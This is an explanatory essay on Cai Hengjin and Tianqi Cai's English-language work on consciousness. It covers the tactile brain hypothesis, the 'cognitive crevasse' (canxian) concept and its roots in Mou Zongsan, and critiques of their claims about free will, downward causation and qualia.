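# Cai Hengjin's English-language papers on the tactile brain and the cognitive crevasse

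## Who is Cai Hengjin, and what has he published in English?

Cai Hengjin is a professor at Wuhan University's School of Computer Science who has proposed a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the sense of self began at a felt boundary between the body and the rest of the world, and minds then built a realm of concepts on that first division. Cai calls such a concept a 认知坎陷, or "cognitive crevasse". A mind makes one by treating many distinct physical events as a single reusable unit. For example, horses differ from one another and each horse changes from minute to minute, but someone who has the concept "horse" can deal with all of them at once.

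Cai has a doctorate in space physics from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, according to *Cai and Cai's Canxian*, a 2025 entry in Closer To Truth's online catalogue of theories of consciousness. At Wuhan he teaches management science and software engineering, and he is deputy director of the Mind Computing Committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. According to the entry, he has researched consciousness and intelligence for thirty years and has a larger scheme with three stages, which he calls "Life" (biological evolution), "Life+" (human civilisation) and "Life++" (the symbiosis of humans and machines). His vocabulary reflects his background in physics. He writes about saddle points, local causality and the editing of four-dimensional spacetime where a philosopher might write about concepts and categories.

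His regular co-author is Tianqi Cai, who has a doctorate in management science and engineering from Wuhan and a master's degree in software engineering from the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse. She teaches at the Hubei Institute of Fine Arts, is a postdoctoral fellow at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, and works on blockchain and natural language processing.

### The problem the theory addresses

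"Consciousness" has several meanings, and here it means felt experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* starts from examples such as running a finger over sandpaper, smelling a skunk and flying into a rage. There is something it is like to undergo each of them, and philosophers call these felt qualities qualia (singular "quale"). Few deny that people have qualia in this broad sense, but philosophers disagree about which mental states have them and how they relate to the physical world.

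That relation is the mind-body problem. In *A Landscape of Consciousness*, the survey behind the Closer To Truth catalogue, Robert Lawrence Kuhn (2024) describes it as the question of how the felt experiences in our minds relate to the neural processes in our brains. The philosopher David Chalmers called the most difficult part of it "the hard problem", a name that Kuhn and nearly everyone else now use. For example, a physiologist can trace the signal from a burned finger to the spinal cord and back to the muscle that pulls the hand away. Even if this fully explains the movement, it doesn't seem to explain why the burn hurts.

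Closer To Truth classifies the Cais' theory as non-reductive physicalism. Physicalism is the view that the world contains only physical things and whatever they make up. Substance dualists reject it and treat the mind as a second kind of stuff. Among physicalists, eliminativists hold that some of the mental states people ordinarily talk about do not exist, while reductive physicalists hold that a pain is a physical process, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. Non-reductive physicalists agree that a person in pain consists entirely of physical matter, but they deny that the facts about pain reduce to facts about neurons. Their position has a long-standing problem, because if physical causes already account for every movement of the body, it is hard to see what remains for a mental fact to do. The Cais address this problem openly by arguing for downward causation, in which a higher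 level of organisation, such as the etiquette of chopsticks, affects the physical parts below it, such as the muscles of the hand.

### The English texts

The earliest confirmed English text is a four-page conference paper, *The Beginning and Evolution of Consciousness* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2016). They first ask whether growing computing power could take artificial intelligence past human intelligence. They then propose that the sensitive touch *Homo sapiens* evolved leads each individual to divide the universe into "Self and Outside World". The other two authors, Wenwei Zhang and Kai Wang, do not appear on the later texts.

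Two preprints followed in 2025, both on PhilPapers, an online index and archive of philosophy. The Closer To Truth entry takes its definition of a cognitive crevasse from one, *The Origin, Evolution, and Future of Consciousness*. It takes its account of felt experience from the other, *Qualia as an Embodied Meaning Interface*, which describes qualia as compressed signals that coordinate the body's specialised systems.

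The entry is a slightly odd item for a bibliography because it is a third-person summary, which both Cais verified on 12 September 2025. But its closing note uses the first person ("our present 'cognitive canxian'"), so the Cais probably wrote at least that part. The entry is good evidence of how they want English readers to understand the theory. Kuhn says explicitly that the catalogue is meant to identify and place theories, without trying to verify them.

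| Date | Title | Authors | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | "The Beginning and Evolution of Consciousness" | H. J. Cai, Tianqi Cai, Wenwei Zhang, Kai Wang | Proceedings of the 2nd International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Engineering (AIIE 2016), Atlantis Press, pp. 219–222 |
| 2025 | "The Origin, Evolution, and Future of Consciousness" | Hengjin Cai, Tianqi Cai | PhilPapers (preprint) |
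| 2025 | "Qualia as an Embodied Meaning Interface" | Hengjin Cai, Tianqi Cai | PhilPapers (preprint) |
| September 2025 (date of verification) | "Cai and Cai's Canxian" | Summary verified by both Cais | Closer To Truth |

No English publications by Cai are confirmed between 2016 and 2025, though some may well exist. Closer To Truth gives "cognitive attractor" as the "original English version" of Cai's term, but the phrase does not appear in the abstract or keywords of the 2016 paper. Cai may have used it in the body of that paper, or in the English abstract of a Chinese article, since Chinese journals commonly print one. It is worth searching under several forms of the name. The conference paper uses "H. J. Cai", the later texts use "Hengjin Cai" or "H. Cai", and one citation in the Closer To Truth entry wrongly gives Tianqi as a surname.

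### "Skin brain" and "tactile brain"

The 2016 paper's first keyword is "the skin brain hypothesis", which refers to the claim about touch and the division of the universe. The Chinese name, 触觉大脑假说, literally means "tactile brain hypothesis". "Tactile" is the better choice because "skin brain" already had other meanings in English.

Fred Keijzer, Marc van Duijn and Pamela Lyon had proposed a "Skin Brain Thesis" in 2013. They argue that the first nervous systems coordinated contractions across a sheet of muscle so that a soft body could move as a whole. They consider this job more basic than the one nervous systems are usually described as doing, which is to take in information from sensors, process it and send commands to the muscles. The "skin" in their thesis is a surface that contracts, whereas Cai uses the word for a surface that feels. A reader who applied the 2013 meaning to his paper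 would wrongly start from movement instead of sensation.

Another use came in April 2016, seven months before Cai's paper, when Torday and Miller (2016) described a "skin-brain" hypothesis that skin and brain share molecular similarities inherited from a common origin. They use it to trace consciousness back to single-celled life and the chemistry of the cell membrane. By 2025 the Cais also placed the origin of the self at the membrane of a single cell, although they argue from the boundary the membrane creates, without relying on its lipids. Nothing in the abstract of Cai's 2016 paper indicates that he and his co-authors had either of these earlier theories in mind.

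### 坎陷 in Mou Zongsan

The theory's central term, 坎陷 (*kanxian*), combines 坎 (*kan*), a pit, with 陷 (*xian*), to sink or fall in. An ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes* explains one character by the other. The modern philosophical use comes from Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), a New Confucian philosopher who left mainland China for Taiwan in 1949 and later worked in Hong Kong. The Cais say the term first appeared in Mou's phrase 良知坎陷 (*liangzhi kanxian*).

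Mou worked it out in a long response to Immanuel Kant, whose three *Critiques* he translated into Chinese. Kant held that we know things only as they appear to us. Knowing a thing as it is in itself would take "intellectual intuition", a direct grasp that Kant thought a divine mind might have but humans could not. Mou replied that humans do have it, in *liangzhi*, the innate moral knowing that Confucians had discussed since Mencius. Moral knowing in this sense does not separate subject from object. For example, when someone sees a child about to fall into a well and is moved to help, the seeing and the being moved are a single response.

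This leaves Mou with a problem about science. Measuring or classifying a thing requires holding it at a distance, as an object, and moral knowing does not do this. Mou's solution is that moral knowing restricts itself, for a moral reason. It temporarily gives up its unity with things and descends to the position of an ordinary observer who faces a world of separate objects. A son who wants to cure his sick father, for example, needs medicine, and nobody can develop medicine without studying the body as an object. Mou also wanted, for political reasons, to show that science and democracy could grow out of the demands of Confucian morality, so that China need not simply import them.

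The Closer To Truth note translates Mou's phrase as "Conscience Trap". But a trap catches its victims against their will, and Mou's sinking is voluntary and temporary. Stephen Angle, an American scholar of Confucian political philosophy, translates the phrase as "self-restriction", which conveys the idea much better.

The note does not explain what the Cais owe to Mou, so one has to compare the two doctrines directly. Both begin with something undivided, from which the knower steps down into a world of separate objects. Both count this step as a gain, since there would be no science without it. Mou's self-restriction first produces a knowing subject set against its objects, and similarly, the earliest cognitive crevasse for the Cais is the Self.

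Almost everything else is different. In Mou, the undivided starting point is a moral mind at one with things, whereas in the Cais it is physical spacetime, a continuous flow of events with no ready-made objects in it. Mou describes a descent from a higher kind of knowing to a lower one, while the Cais describe a "bottom-up genesis" that begins with a cell and reaches culture much later, with conscience playing no part in starting it. Mou uses 坎陷 for something that moral knowing does, but the Cais use it mainly for a countable product, of which a mind has a great many, such as "bottle" and "flight". The Cais also replace Mou's reason for the sinking with survival, since an organism that can group events into units can act faster than one that has to follow the physics.

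Someone who rejected Mou's moral metaphysics outright could still accept the whole theory, so the theory is not an application of his philosophy.

### Attractor, crevasse, canxian

"Attractor" is a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and would be a natural choice for someone trained in physics. It means a state, or set of states, towards which a system settles from many different starting points. For example, if a quantity $x$ changes according to $dx/dt = -x$, it decays towards zero whatever value it starts from, so zero is the attractor. People often picture this as a ball rolling downhill in a landscape. Astral Codex Ten's *The First Canal Paper*, a blog post about computational psychiatry, describes an attractor as a steep, deep valley that is easy to fall into and hard to leave. This picture makes it easier to see how Cai could have got from 坎陷 to "attractor", because an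 attractor in such a landscape is a pit. It also illustrates how a concept gathers many cases into one, since balls that start from a thousand different places end up at the same spot, much as a thousand different animals all count as "horse".

The word "attractor" already had a meaning in neuroscience. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes attractor dynamics as stable, self-sustaining patterns of activity in neural circuits. An attractor of that kind belongs to one brain, whereas the Cais require that a workable concept pass from one person to another. The full phrase "cognitive attractor" also has another use in English. *Patterns with gravitational power*, a chapter in an open textbook from Berkeley, introduces it alongside cognitive bias and imitated desire, among the patterns that bend people's interpretations without their intending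 it. The Cais define their concept as a "creative, non-linear editing" of spacetime by a subject, which is more active than a ball rolling into a valley.

"Crevasse" is closest to the Chinese characters. A web search for "cognitive crevasse" together with Cai's name found no text in which Cai uses it, and the Closer To Truth note on the history of the English term lists nothing between "attractor" and "canxian". The word keeps the pit and the sense of falling in, but an English reader will think of a crack in a glacier, which is dangerous and useless and splits what used to be whole. The splitting is partly apt, since the theory begins by dividing self from world. But the rest of the theory is about joining many events and treating them as one, which "crevasse" doesn't convey.

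"Canxian" brings no such associations because it means nothing in English. The Cais can define it from scratch, and they have coined the verb "canxianize" and named a doctrine "Canxian Monism". But the word gives readers no hint of its meaning, and its spelling causes further difficulty. In pinyin, the standard romanisation of Chinese, 坎陷 is *kanxian*. The entry gives the pronunciation as "can-shian", with a hard *c*, but in pinyin *c* stands for a *ts* sound, so anyone who has learned some Chinese will mispronounce it. A search for "canxian" will also miss the English-language scholarship on Mou, which uses *kanxian*.

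## How is touch supposed to produce a self, and what separates it from a machine?

In 2016 Cai and colleagues argued from the evolution of touch to a difference between people and machines. Their abstract gives the argument in this order:

1. In the course of evolution, *Homo sapiens* acquired a sensitive sense of touch.
2. On the basis of touch, each individual divides the universe into Self and Outside World.
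3. The universe obeys physical equations, but it can still evolve in different directions, especially because of "saddle points".
4. Free will can play a part in which direction it takes.
5. Thinking beings take an active part in the evolution of the physical world, and their intelligence is "entangled with subjective biases", unlike the algorithmic computing of machines.

Steps 1 and 2 are the tactile brain hypothesis, under its earlier name of "skin brain". Steps 3 and 4 are a separate argument about physics, and a reader could accept either pair and reject the other. The Self connects the two pairs, since touch produces it and it then presumably makes the choices. The abstract gives no argument that a Self produced this way would have free will.

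Step 2 also needs a mechanism, because it isn't obvious why touch should produce a self when sight doesn't. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty pointed to one possibility. If you press your left hand with your right, you feel both touching and being touched, but if you press a table, you feel only touching. Looking at your hand doesn't give you a second sensation like this. An infant could use the difference between pressing itself and pressing other things to sort surfaces into its own body and everything else.

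Even so, a robot with pressure sensors could sort surfaces by the same rule, and nobody would conclude from this alone that it felt anything. The hard problem, one of the paper's keywords, concerns this gap between sorting surfaces and having a felt self. The restriction to *Homo sapiens* is also questionable. Rats have very sensitive whiskers and elephants have very sensitive trunks, so if the argument is right, either human touch differs from theirs in some important way or rats and elephants also divide the universe in two.

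### From human skin to the cell membrane

By 2025 the Cais dated the first self billions of years earlier than they had before. In the summary they verified for Closer To Truth, the Self begins when a single-celled organism's membrane separates an inside ("me") from an outside ("not-me"). They call this boundary the "initial material carrier of The Self". They also think it gives Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" a physical basis, because the membrane separates the thinker from its surroundings before any thinking happens.

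This removes the difficulty about rats and elephants, but it leaves human skin without an obvious role. The words "skin" and "touch" don't appear in the 2025 summary. The two versions could be reconciled if the membrane gave living things a self in a thin sense, and sensitive touch much later allowed humans to notice it and form a concept of it. This reading is reasonable, though the Cais do not offer it in the summary. It would also make touch one of several routes to self-awareness, a weaker claim than they made in 2016.

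The two versions also differ on feeling. In the 2016 version, the individual feels the boundary, since touch is a sense. In the 2025 version, the Cais treat felt experience as a later development that complex organisms needed to coordinate their nervous, immune and hormonal systems. A bacterium has no such systems, so it would apparently have a self without feeling anything.

A boundary is probably not enough for a self. A soap bubble has an inside and an outside but no self. A cell is a better candidate because it repairs its membrane, controls what passes through, and dies if it fails at either. But then the membrane matters only as part of the work of staying alive.

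The Cais' account also has a logical problem. In it, a subject makes every cognitive crevasse, but the Self was the first one, so no subject existed to make it. They can correctly answer that chemistry built the membrane without a subject, but then no subject edited anything, and the Self does not fit their definition of a crevasse.

### Research on touch and the bodily self

Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how touch contributes to the bodily self, the sense of having a particular body and being located in it. Their work bears on step 2 of the 2016 argument, but not on other parts of Cai's theory, such as whether free will acts at saddle points or whether the first self was a cell.

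Some of this work supports the emphasis on touch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Touch*, researchers think touch is one of the first senses to develop, and it extends across the whole body instead of having a single organ. Ciaunica, Roepstorff and colleagues (2021), in *Whatever Next and Close to My Self*, write that people experience themselves through touch well before they can recognise themselves in a mirror. They argue that touch comes before vision in building an infant's model of itself and the world. Their proposal is theoretical and draws on developmental findings.

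In the 2016 paper, touch divides the universe into self and world. Ciaunica and colleagues disagree with Cai, because they think touch separates the two and connects them at the same time, since nobody can feel an object without also feeling their own body. They apply this to depersonalisation disorder, in which people feel detached from their self, their body and the world. If separation from the world produced a self, one might expect these people to have an especially strong sense of self, but they feel detached from their self as well. Ciaunica and colleagues hypothesise that closer contact with the world and other people might help these patients recover their sense of self.

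Another difficulty is that your own touch and another person's touch produce the same stimulus at the skin, as *Altered processing of self-produced sensations in psychosis at cortical and spinal levels* (2025) notes. To tell them apart, the brain has to use other information, such as its predictions about the body's own movements. It usually dampens sensations it can predict. Someone picking a cherry, for example, feels the cherry clearly but hardly notices their arm moving.

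Brain imaging shows this reduced response to self-touch. In the 2026 study *Attenuation of self-produced touch in the posterior insula reflects body image disturbances*, researchers compared brain activity during self-touch and while touching an object, in healthy women and women with anorexia nervosa. In the healthy women, self-touch reduced activity on both sides of the brain in the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. Touch from another person increased activity there relative to baseline. In the women with anorexia, self-touch increased activity in the right posterior insula. The effect was 6.56 times its standard error (*p* = 0.001), which would be very unlikely if there were no real difference. The researchers link the pattern to disturbed body image.

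This is good evidence that the brain distinguishes touch that comes from the self from touch that comes from outside, as step 2 requires. But how self-touch feels depends on which body part touches which. In the first of four experiments in *Predictability and Agency Shape Self-Touch Perception* (2026), participants preferred the feel of another person's skin to their own when they stroked a forearm with their palm, preferred their own when they stroked a palm with their forearm, and had no preference when the two body parts matched. The later experiments showed that the feel of self-touch also depends on which part moves and who controls the movement.

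Vision can even shift the boundary of the body. An experiment in *Body ownership gates tactile awareness by reshaping the somatosensory functional connectivity* (December 2025) used the rubber hand illusion, in which a fake hand comes to feel like one's own. The researchers stroked each participant's real hand and a fake hand, in time with each other to produce the illusion and out of time as a control. A robotic hand then touched either the real hand or the fake one, and participants rated how much they felt. After the illusion, they rated touches they only saw land on the fake hand higher, and touches on their real hand lower, than in the control condition.

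In this experiment, what participants felt depended on which hand they took to be theirs. This is awkward for Cai, because if touch were the foundation of the self, what belongs to the self should depend on what a person feels. Cai could reply that the illusion starts only because someone strokes the real hand, so touch still contributes to it. That is fair, but the illusion also requires seeing the fake hand.

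In *Brain mechanisms underlying self-other distinction for bodily self-recognition*, Oka and Isoda (2026) review the literature and conclude that the brain recognises its own body by combining signals from sight, touch and movement. They propose that it keeps updating the probability that what it perceives is itself, using appearance, whether events coincide with its own actions, and its perspective on them. In this model, touch is one source of evidence and has no special priority over the others.

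The result closest to Cai's interest in consciousness comes from Lanfranco, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception*. Researchers had long believed that the brain processes many signals from the body without awareness. Using bodily illusions and computational modelling, Lanfranco and colleagues found that perception of the bodily self is closely connected to conscious awareness. This makes it more plausible that selfhood and consciousness are linked, but a connection in present-day people can't show that one produced the other in evolution.

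### Saddle points and free will

Step 3 relies on saddle points, which get their name from the shape of a horse's saddle. A ball placed on a saddle rolls towards the middle if it starts at the front or back, and away from the middle if it starts slightly to one side. The simplest equations with this behaviour are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y.$$

Their solutions are $x = x_0e^{t}$ and $y = y_0e^{-t}$, where $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the starting values. Any distance from the middle grows in the $x$ direction and shrinks in the $y$ direction. Suppose two balls both start at $y = 1$, one with $x = 0.001$ and the other with $x = -0.001$:

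| Time | $x$ of first ball | $x$ of second ball | $y$ of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0.033 | −0.033 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0.0009 |

The balls travel almost together for the first half of the time, then separate. By $t = 7$ a difference of 0.002 has grown to about 2.2. This appealed to someone looking for a place for free will in physics because a mind that could nudge the world near a saddle point would need almost no force to change what happened next.

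But under the equations, each ball's starting position completely fixes its path. A ball that starts at $x = 0.001$ goes to the right every time. A person who can't measure the starting position accurately enough can't predict the direction, but this is a limit on the person's knowledge. A ball that starts at exactly $x = 0$ has no choice either, since it moves to the middle and stays there.

Cai and colleagues also appeal to the world's many "degrees of freedom". In physics, these are the independent quantities needed to describe a system, such as the position of each particle. A system can have many of them and still have only one possible future.

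For free will to make a difference, something has to supply the nudge. If the nudge comes from the brain, and the brain follows physical equations, then those equations already determine which way the ball will go. If it comes from outside physics, then the universe does not follow physical equations, which contradicts the first half of step 3. Quantum randomness could supply a nudge that nothing earlier had fixed, but a random nudge is not a choice.

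The abstract doesn't answer this objection. In the 2025 summary, the Cais don't mention saddle points and rely on downward causation to explain how minds affect matter. They could still keep part of the 2016 argument by adopting compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided that it comes from the person's own reasons. Saddle points would then help explain how a faint signal in the brain can have large effects, but they would no longer show that physics leaves a direction for the will to select.

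Kelso (2016) uses the mathematics of nonlinear dynamics for a more modest purpose, to explain how a baby becomes an agent. If a ribbon ties a baby's foot to a mobile, the baby's kicks move the mobile, and the movement prompts more kicking. Kelso argues that this feedback can lead the baby to discover, quite suddenly, that it makes things happen. The account doesn't require the laws of physics to be indeterministic.

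### Machines

Saddle points can't separate people from machines, because machines encounter them too. Antikythera's *Other Minds* discusses whether a self-driving car can make a choice at a T-junction. Its example is DAVE-2, an Nvidia system that turns the image from a front-facing camera directly into a steering position. A slight difference in the image might determine whether the car goes left or right. This sensitivity can't give a person free will unless it also gives the car free will.

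That leaves the "subjective biases" of step 5, which presumably arise because someone who has divided the world into self and everything else sees things according to how they affect that self. A hungry person, for example, notices the bakery. A sorting algorithm, by contrast, gives the same answer whoever runs it. But bias alone doesn't distinguish a self from a machine, because language models also pick up many biases from the text they learn from. Cai needs a bias that belongs to a subject for whom things can go well or badly. A chess program doesn't have this kind of bias, because it is designed to reach winning positions but isn't harmed by losing.

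In 2016 Cai and colleagues called it an open question whether computing power could take AI past human intelligence. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is evidence of the AI's capability, but it doesn't show whether the AI is conscious.

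The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we don't know whether AI systems are or soon will be conscious. Some AI architectures are starting to resemble those that many scientists associate with consciousness, but experience might depend on biological processes that chips can't reproduce. Either answer is a problem for Cai's theory. If today's AI has no self, a system can do mathematics at the highest level without the biases that he and his co-authors associated with intelligence. If it does have a self, a self requires neither human skin nor a cell membrane.

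The Cais' later English work is less concerned with keeping people and machines apart. Between the consciousness papers of 2016 and 2025, Cai published in English mainly on computing. The *Hengjin Cai* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists papers from every year between 2018 and 2023, many on blockchains and data security. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in agreement, so that no participant can rewrite it alone. One of the papers, a 2021 article in *AI and Ethics*, is about reaching consensus with humans through blockchain as an ethical rule for strong AI.

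The human-machine symbiosis that Cai calls "Life++" goes further. The Closer To Truth summary does not cover how it would work, or whether the machine would have its own self or share in a human one. The Cais seem to leave open the possibility of a machine with its own self, since the same page lists "conscious AI systems" among Tianqi Cai's research interests.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) proposes a way to look for a machine's boundary between self and world. Researchers would place artificial agents in a simulated environment with objects, hazards and opportunities for self-repair. Some disturbances to an agent's simulated body would come from its own actions and others from the environment. An agent with a working boundary should find the disturbances it caused less surprising and respond more strongly to those from the environment,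 much as the healthy women's brains responded less to their own touch. If an agent with no skin or membrane passed this test, the Cais would have to either accept that it has a self or explain what living boundaries have that its boundary lacks.

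## What is a cognitive crevasse, and what is it meant to explain?

In the Cais' 2025 theory, the physical world is a continuous spread of events that each affect only their immediate neighbours, and minds divide this spread into reusable units called cognitive crevasses. This account follows the summary in Closer To Truth.

The papers give "flight" as one example but don't work through it. A sparrow beating its wings, a hawk circling on warm air and a bat chasing a moth differ in almost every physical detail. Even one sparrow's trip from hedge to roof has no sharp beginning, since the legs push, the wings open and the feet leave the branch in one continuous movement. Someone with the concept ignores all this and counts each case as flight. They can then apply the concept to a bird they have never seen, teach it to a child who knows only pigeons, or extend it to machines. In 1799 the English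 engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings to hold it up and a separate device to push it forward. Birds do both jobs by flapping, but Cayley could look for another way because he no longer equated flight with flapping.

The Cais call this "editing" spacetime. That can't be literally true of the past, because thinking about the sparrow does nothing to it. The edit changes the thinker's picture of events, and changes the world only when someone later builds the aircraft.

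It is also doubtful that minds do all the dividing. The Cais say that a mind groups "similar but distinct" processes, so the similarity must exist before the grouping. Every atom of gold has 79 protons whether or not anyone has the concept "gold". The Cais seem to partly accept this, since they describe intelligence as an ability to "discover" cognitive crevasses as well as to use them. A moderate version of the theory, in which similarities exist in the world and minds choose which ones to use, would keep most of what is interesting.

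### Shared concepts and non-locality

The Cais say a viable cognitive crevasse must be transferable, meaning that other minds can understand and use it. Otherwise, a concept would die with the person who made it, and there would be no culture or public knowledge. They also use transferability to explain how a meaning can outlast the physical thing that carries it, as with historical sites. The Ise shrine in Japan is a good example because its priests have it rebuilt in new timber every twenty years, yet visitors still regard it as the same ancient shrine.

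Transferability is too strong a condition for having a concept at all, though. An octopus grows up without its parents and teaches nothing to its young, yet it can learn to tell one kind of object from another, so it seems to group events into units without passing them on. The word "viable" suggests a weaker reading, in which transferability determines which concepts survive in a community.

Transferability is also part of what the Cais mean when they call consciousness non-local. A concept has no single place or date. "Flight" covers events on every continent and in every century, and many people have the concept at once. In physics, "non-locality" instead means that measurements on distant entangled particles can be more strongly correlated than any theory of purely local causes allows. The Cais' theory doesn't depend on this effect. If anything, the effect is a slight problem for the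 theory, because it makes the physical world less strictly local than the Cais say.

A bigger problem is that many unconscious things are non-local in the Cais' sense. An image-recognition program can group thousands of different photographs under "horse", and an engineer can copy its settings to a machine in another country. The grouping is reusable, transferable and in two places at once. The Cais could reply that a cognitive crevasse needs a subject, and that the program isn't one. But then the explanation of consciousness depends on the subject, and non-locality only describes what conscious minds produce.

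### Causation re-engineering

The Cais define intelligence as causation re-engineering, the ability to find and use cognitive crevasses to build new causal paths toward a goal. For example, someone who wants to cook dinner works back from that goal to a chain of steps: strike the match, light the gas, heat the pan. The Cais call this "psychological causality". It takes a second and replaces tracking the molecules in the match head, a calculation that no organism could finish.

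The Cais offer this as an answer to David Hume's problem of induction. Hume pointed out that when one billiard ball hits another, we see the first ball move, the contact, and the second ball move, but never a necessary connection between them. He therefore asked what entitles us to expect the same result next time. The Cais answer that minds create the necessary connection, because it guides action and helps them survive.

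Hume had already said most of this. In his *Treatise* of 1739, he argued that repeatedly seeing one event follow another gives the mind a habit of expecting the second after the first, and that our idea of necessity comes from this habit. In the later *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, he added that our species could not survive without the habit. He could not find a justification for it, and the Cais don't supply one either.

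Usefulness can't fill the gap by itself, because a false belief can be useful. For centuries people believed that bad air from marshes caused malaria. Draining the marshes often worked, but only because it removed the water in which mosquitoes breed. Anyone who tried to sweeten the air instead would have failed. Even when a belief has always worked, expecting it to keep working relies on induction, which is what Hume questioned.

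The Cais could make a more modest argument, based on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's claim that if any method of predicting the future succeeds, induction will. On that view, we are right to use induction even though we can't show that it will work, much as a patient with one possible cure is right to try it. This would justify using induction without proving any particular causal belief.

The theory also contains a tension. The Cais say that minds made "causality itself" during evolution, but also that local causality governs the physical world from which minds evolved. They need to separate causation, which existed before life, from the concept of causation, which came later. The success of causation re-engineering then depends on how well the concept fits causation itself. Cayley's design was promising because of how air moves past a wing, which does not depend on psychology.

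### Chopsticks and the exclusion argument

The Cais claim that downward causation gives concepts real power over matter, as when etiquette guides a hand holding chopsticks. For example, a diner who has learned not to stand chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, because it resembles an offering of incense to the dead, lays them flat. On their account, the rule guided her hand.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument that it could not have, at least if non-reductive physicalism is true. Applied to the diner, his exclusion argument runs as follows:

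1. Her hand moves because of signals from her brain, and these physical causes are enough to produce the movement.
2. Her knowledge of the rule is not identical to any physical state of her brain.
3. The movement doesn't have two separate, complete causes, in the way that a man might die from two bullets that hit him at once.
4. So her knowledge of the rule does not cause the movement.

The Cais have to reject one of the first three steps. If they reject the first, they abandon their view that only physical processes exist at the fundamental level. If they reject the second, their theory becomes reductive. They don't discuss Kim in the summary, and the chopstick example doesn't rebut his argument. People who know the rule move differently from people who don't, but a reductive physicalist can explain this by saying that learning the rule changed the diner's brain.

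Their best option is to question the third step. The diner knows the rule by having a brain in some such state, so the rule and the brain state are not two separate causes like the bullets. The philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that is trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its exact shade, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, the diner would have laid her chopsticks flat even if a few thousand of her neurons had fired differently, as long as she still knew the rule, but she might not have if she had never learned it.

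This is a respectable sense of "cause". Doctors use it when they say that smoking causes cancer without specifying which molecule damaged which cell. It also requires no gap in physics, unlike the free will at saddle points that Cai and colleagues proposed in 2016. But it supports a weaker claim than the one the Cais make. Kim would say that the neurons still do all the causing, and that the rule only helps us describe which of those causes matter. The custom can also affect the diner's hand only through her own brain, however many other people share it.

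### Feeling as a signal

The third claim is the most ambitious, because the Cais present it as a solution to the hard problem. They describe qualia as an embodied meaning interface, in which the signal that coordinates the body's systems has high priority and low bandwidth, meaning it is urgent and carries little detail. Pain, for example, compresses a complicated state of damaged tissue into a simple message, "pain = avoidance needed", that every system can use.

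Such a signal could leave out most of the detail of an injury. As a rough illustration, suppose that twenty measurements describe an injury and each can take ten values, giving $10^{20}$ possible states. If the pain conveys only one of a hundred locations and one of ten intensities, there are 1,000 possible signals, each covering $10^{17}$ states on average. The same many-to-one grouping produces "flight", which is why the two halves of the theory fit together well.

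*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) gives a reason why our senses evolved to provide so little detail, one that would also fit the Cais' account. More detailed senses might let us track our own digestion and blood sugar, and we would be harder to fool with substances that taste good but don't nourish us. But such precision has physical limits, and greater accuracy requires more complexity.

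Other researchers had already proposed much of this. *The purpose of qualia* (2022) suggests that a simple movement in a "qualia space" with few dimensions could stand for a complex movement in a space with many. According to *The value of consciousness*, experience evolved to signal roughly how good or bad a state is for the organism, which can act on the signal without understanding why doing so helps. The Cais' formula for pain is especially close to a view that *Consciousness at sea* attributes to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that an unpleasant experience is a command to get less of that experience. The Cais add the link to concepts and the idea that feeling coordinates the immune and hormonal systems as well as behaviour.

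That second addition is probably wrong as it stands. Surgery under general anaesthesia still raises a patient's stress hormones and alters immune activity, although the patient feels nothing, so these systems can evidently coordinate without pain. A 2012 paper, *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”*, avoids this problem by claiming only that consciousness integrates the systems that influence skeletal muscle, the kind we use to move about. The Cais would do better to say, similarly, that pain coordinates what the whole animal does.

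Even then, it isn't clear why the signal has to be felt. A fire alarm in a large building compresses readings from hundreds of detectors into one urgent message, which closes doors, stops lifts and calls the fire brigade. It coordinates specialised systems, but nobody thinks it suffers. *Consciousness Research Through Pain* draws a related distinction between nociception, the detection of injury, and pain, the unpleasant experience that can follow. The Cais explain why an animal would need nociception and a way to broadcast the result. *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* reports David Chalmers's objection that all such accounts explain at best what consciousness does or what causes it.

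The Cais don't answer this in the summary, but other scientists have tried to. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms concedes that one can sensibly ask why seeing doesn't go on "in the dark", with no inner feel. He thinks it perverse to ask the same about emotional arousal, because such arousal is the arousal of feeling. That is true by definition, so the question becomes why the brain's regulation of the body amounts to emotional arousal in his sense when the fire alarm's regulation of the building does not.

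*Why Uncertainty Is Essential for Consciousness* offers a better suggestion, that feelings make an animal consider what to do instead of applying a fixed rule. Someone trapped under fallen rocks can use pain to work out which limbs are badly hurt and which might still move. This would explain why reflexes are not enough. But a chess program also compares possible moves before choosing one, so considering what to do doesn't obviously require feeling either.

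The Cais' own explanation of why experience is subjective relies on personal history. An input such as a pinprick sets off a "dynamic resonance mode" in the network of meanings that a body has built up over its life. Since no two bodies have the same history, your pain differs from mine. This seems right as an account of why feelings differ, but it doesn't explain why there are feelings at all. A nurse and a child who has had a frightening stay in hospital will probably experience the same needle differently. Two old pianos also respond differently to the same key because of how their owners have played and stored them, but their histories don't explain why there would be anything it is like to be a piano.

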